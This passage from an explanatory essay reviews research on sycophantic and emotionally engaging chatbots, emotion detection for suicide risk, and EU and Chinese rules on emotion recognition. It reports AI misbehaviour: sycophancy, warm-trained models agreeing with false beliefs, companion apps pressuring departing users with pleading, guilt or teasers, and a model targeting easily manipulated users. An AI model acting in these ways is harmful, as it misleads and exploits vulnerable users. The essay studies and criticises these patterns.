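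Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, included a neutral AI and followed 1,364 people in the United States for three weeks. Those in the AI groups discussed personal matters with their assigned chatbot every other day. People with the sycophantic version felt better and more understood after the conversations than people with the neutral one. By the end they were slightly less satisfied with their real social lives (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent no less time with others.

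One possible explanation is that friends and family were as understanding as ever but looked worse compared with an AI that always seemed to understand. People in the neutral group felt 0.56 points more understood by the people in their lives than by the AI, while in the sycophantic group the gap was only 0.13. The effect is small, and the researchers had preregistered this measure as exploratory. It is also unclear whether people enjoyed their friends less or just rated them more strictly.

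In a separate test, 500 people tried unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging AIs, and 54.6% most wanted to keep talking to the sycophantic one. A perfect measure of pleasure would probably have scored it highest too, because these users really were pleased.

### Warmth and mistakes

If an assistant detects that someone is sad, the obvious response is to be warm. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested how training for warmth affects accuracy. They took chatbot replies from real conversations, rewrote them to sound warmer while trying to keep the content, and trained five models on them. The warm models' error rate on questions about medicine, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories was on average 7.43 percentage points higher than that of the original models.

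When the user expressed sadness along with the question, the gap grew to 11.9 points. Anger and happiness made no significant difference. The warm models were also more likely to agree with a false belief the user stated, such as that the Earth is flat.

When three of the models were trained the same way on curt, neutral replies instead, their accuracy mostly held steady or improved, so the warmth probably caused the loss of accuracy. The researchers think models learn this link from human writing, in which people being kind often avoid contradicting each other. The warmer models' scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics barely changed, except in the smallest model, so a developer relying on those tests could easily have missed the problem.

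All five models are now old, and a developer could train for warmth and accuracy together. But the result is still a problem for any system that reads emotion in order to respond kindly. If the system correctly detects that a user is sad, it could reply in the warm style that makes errors most likely, when that user may be least able to check them.

### Weeks and months of conversation

A single conversation can't show whether a chatbot is good for someone over time. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab in which 981 adults used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice.

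On average, participants became slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. The study had no group without a chatbot, so the time of year could explain both changes. People who talked to the chatbot for longer each day ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for how they had started. But the researchers didn't control how long people talked, so the link may exist because people having a lonely month talked more. People used the expressive voice for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text. For the same amount of use, people with either voice were slightly less lonely than people with text, but this advantage faded among heavy users.

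In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied a chatbot's friendliness by steering it to be more or less *relationship-seeking*. The more relationship-seeking versions did things like joke, claim feelings and show a personal interest in the user. Each of 2,028 British adults talked to one of five versions every weekday for four weeks. In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the versions steered the other way. By the twentieth, the difference was 4 points. Over the same weeks, people became sadder about conversations ending, and more so with the relationship-seeking versions.

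About 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, which resembles the split between wanting and liking in addiction, though in a much milder form. The relationship-seeking versions lifted people's mood slightly after each conversation, but after a month they had made no detectable difference to emotional health or social connection. The estimated effect on emotional health was almost exactly zero, with a margin of 0.05 standard deviations either way, so a large benefit or harm to the average user is unlikely. Moderately relationship-seeking versions appealed most and produced the most attachment, and the typical model released in 2025 was already fairly close to that level of relationship-seeking.

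Some studies are more favourable. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) reports that people who used a chatbot daily for a week felt less lonely after each session. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites evidence that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to a human stranger, and better than watching YouTube. It also describes a study in which texting a fellow participant every day worked better than texting a chatbot, and a six-week study in which students given a wellness-oriented companion fared better than students without one. The relief is evidently real, but it is uncertain what happens once people have organised part of their lives around it.

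Two studies from late 2026 suggest that chatbots may replace some contact with other people. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one. The longer break made people slightly less lonely, and the difference remained two weeks after they resumed using AI. They also met more people in person. Most used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and without it they asked other people for help. Participants knew which group they were in, which may have affected their answers, but the study has the comparison that the OpenAI and MIT trial lacked.

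In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran two surveys, about a year apart, of people who use Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. People who were more involved with their chatbots at the second survey spent less time with others in person and had lower well-being. The finding doesn't show which came first, and only 439 of the 1,182 participants answered the second survey.

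If the crowding-out is real, it can happen without flattery. A user could be rightly pleased with an assistant's excellent answer about a tax form and, because of it, never call a sister who knows about tax. Measuring the user's pleasure during the conversation would not detect that loss.

### Apps that won't say goodbye

Companion apps are a different case, in which people stay without being pleased. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, had GPT-4o play a user on six popular apps, chat briefly and then say goodbye, 200 times on each. Five of the apps answered an average of 37.4% of the goodbyes with emotional pressure, from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did.

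The researchers then tried such replies on 1,161 adults who had just spent 15 minutes with a chatbot and told it they were leaving.

| Chatbot's reply to the goodbye | Extra time (seconds) | Extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| A friendly goodbye | 16 | 0.23 |
| Pleading that it needs the user | 42 | 0.93 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 43 | 0.98 |
| Complaining that it got no answer | 55 | 1.46 |
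| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 63 | 1.59 |
| Hinting that it has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.60 |

Curiosity and anger, not enjoyment, explained the extra messages. In a sample of people who wrote back, three-quarters repeated that they were leaving, many of them politely. In a later experiment, the same tactics made people more inclined to stop using the app.

An app designed to keep people talking would count these replies as a success, but one that recognised pleasure accurately would not. Recognising emotion accurately can therefore protect users from some exploitative designs.

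### What developers ask of their assistants

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026 to set out how the model should behave and why, asks Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend who cares about us is engaging, and not to encourage reliance that the person wouldn't endorse on reflection. Someone who wants working code may be happy never to learn programming, so relying on Claude for code is fine. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude may give it while also encouraging other sources of support. The test of endorsement on reflection is close to an informed-desire theory of well-being. But the constitution also treats honesty and human connection as marks of real care, and flattery and isolation as corrosive, which is closer to an objective-list theory.

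OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, tells its models not to be sycophantic. In October 2025, OpenAI added a section on respecting users' real-world ties, which discourages replies that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant.

To act on such rules, a system has to detect when something is wrong, and both companies look for signs of distress mainly in what people write. On Anthropic's own app, a small separate model scans conversations for signs of suicide risk or self-harm and can trigger a banner with helplines. OpenAI sends some sensitive conversations to models that reason for longer before they reply. In October 2025, it estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users sent messages with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that another 0.15% showed heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users,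 so each group included over a million people.

OpenAI also reported that, after an update, GPT-5's replies met the company's standards in 91% of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77%, and in 97% of those about emotional reliance, up from 50%. Clinicians who judged such replies agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time, so the 97% score reflects agreement with OpenAI's written standards more than with clinicians in general.

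In December 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that showed a clear risk of suicide or self-harm. In longer conversations the figure was 86%, compared with 56% for an earlier model, Opus 4.1. Long conversations are harder because signs of risk may build up gradually. Dependence would also develop in long conversations. Newer models have since replaced both models.

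These scores measure whether a reply looks right to a judge, not whether the user was better off a month later. Researchers did try to measure that in the loneliness trials.

### What the law forbids and requires

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned using AI to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. In its guidelines, the European Commission interprets this exception narrowly, so employers can't rely on it to monitor staff for stress or burnout in general. Pain and tiredness don't count as emotions under the Act, so a system that warns a drowsy pilot isn't banned. Detecting a smile isn't banned either, as long as the system doesn't infer that the person is happy. Barrett made the same distinction between detecting a scowl and detecting anger.

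The guidelines apply the ban only to inferences from biometric data, such as faces, voices and heartbeats. Under the ban, a program may not infer an employee's mood from the rhythm of their typing but may infer it from the words they typed, although data-protection law still applies. Picard's imaginary piano teacher would be illegal in a European music school because it watched the pupil's face, but a text tutor that worked out from a pupil's messages that they were miserable would not be.

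Whether this makes sense depends on the purpose of the ban. The Act's preamble cites doubts about the scientific basis of emotion recognition, and on that ground it is reasonable to treat faces more strictly than words, which are a better guide to whether someone is pleased. But if the aim is to keep workers' feelings private from their employers, the ban should not leave out the analysis of words, since that method works best.

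Outside work and education, the Act permits most emotion recognition from biometric data but classes it as high-risk. In May 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the requirements for these systems until December 2027.

China's rules for human-like AI services address the opposite concern. In December 2025, the country's internet regulator published a draft that required providers to be able to assess users' emotions and dependence on the service, and to intervene in cases of extreme emotion or addiction. If a user spoke explicitly of suicide, the draft required a human to take over the conversation and contact a guardian or emergency contact. Providers also had to remind people to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and companion services could not obstruct a user who wanted to leave. Most of the replies in the table above would break that last rule. The government issued final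 measures in April 2026, and they took effect in July. Since November 2025, New York has required operators of AI companions to have a protocol for detecting signs of suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services.

### Protection from emotion reading, and protection by it

A rule that requires companies to notice despair also requires them to screen users who aren't in despair. Suppose that 0.15% of a million users are at risk of suicide, and that a detector catches 95% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. It will flag 1,425 people who are at risk and 9,985 who aren't, so only about one flag in eight will be right. That is acceptable if a flag leads to a banner with a helpline number, which does little harm to someone flagged by mistake. It is much harder to justify if a flag leads to a call to the person's parents or the police. People who expect such a call may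 also stop telling the chatbot how they feel, and the detector would then miss some of the people it was meant to find.

A company can also use the same reading to help users or to exploit them. If it can tell who is lonely and dependent, it can encourage them to see their friends. Or it can single them out, as Williams and colleagues' model did with its most easily manipulated users, and offer them a subscription when they are least able to resist.

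A law could therefore regulate how a company uses a reading as well as whether it may take one. It could require a chatbot to respond to signs of suicidal thinking but forbid the company to use those signs in advertising, pricing or training rewards. China's draft went some way towards this by requiring separate consent before providers could train models on sensitive personal information from users' conversations. Enforcement would be difficult because a language model often makes no separate record of the reading for an inspector to trace. It processes signs of sadness along with the rest of what the user writes, and those signs may affect its next reply.
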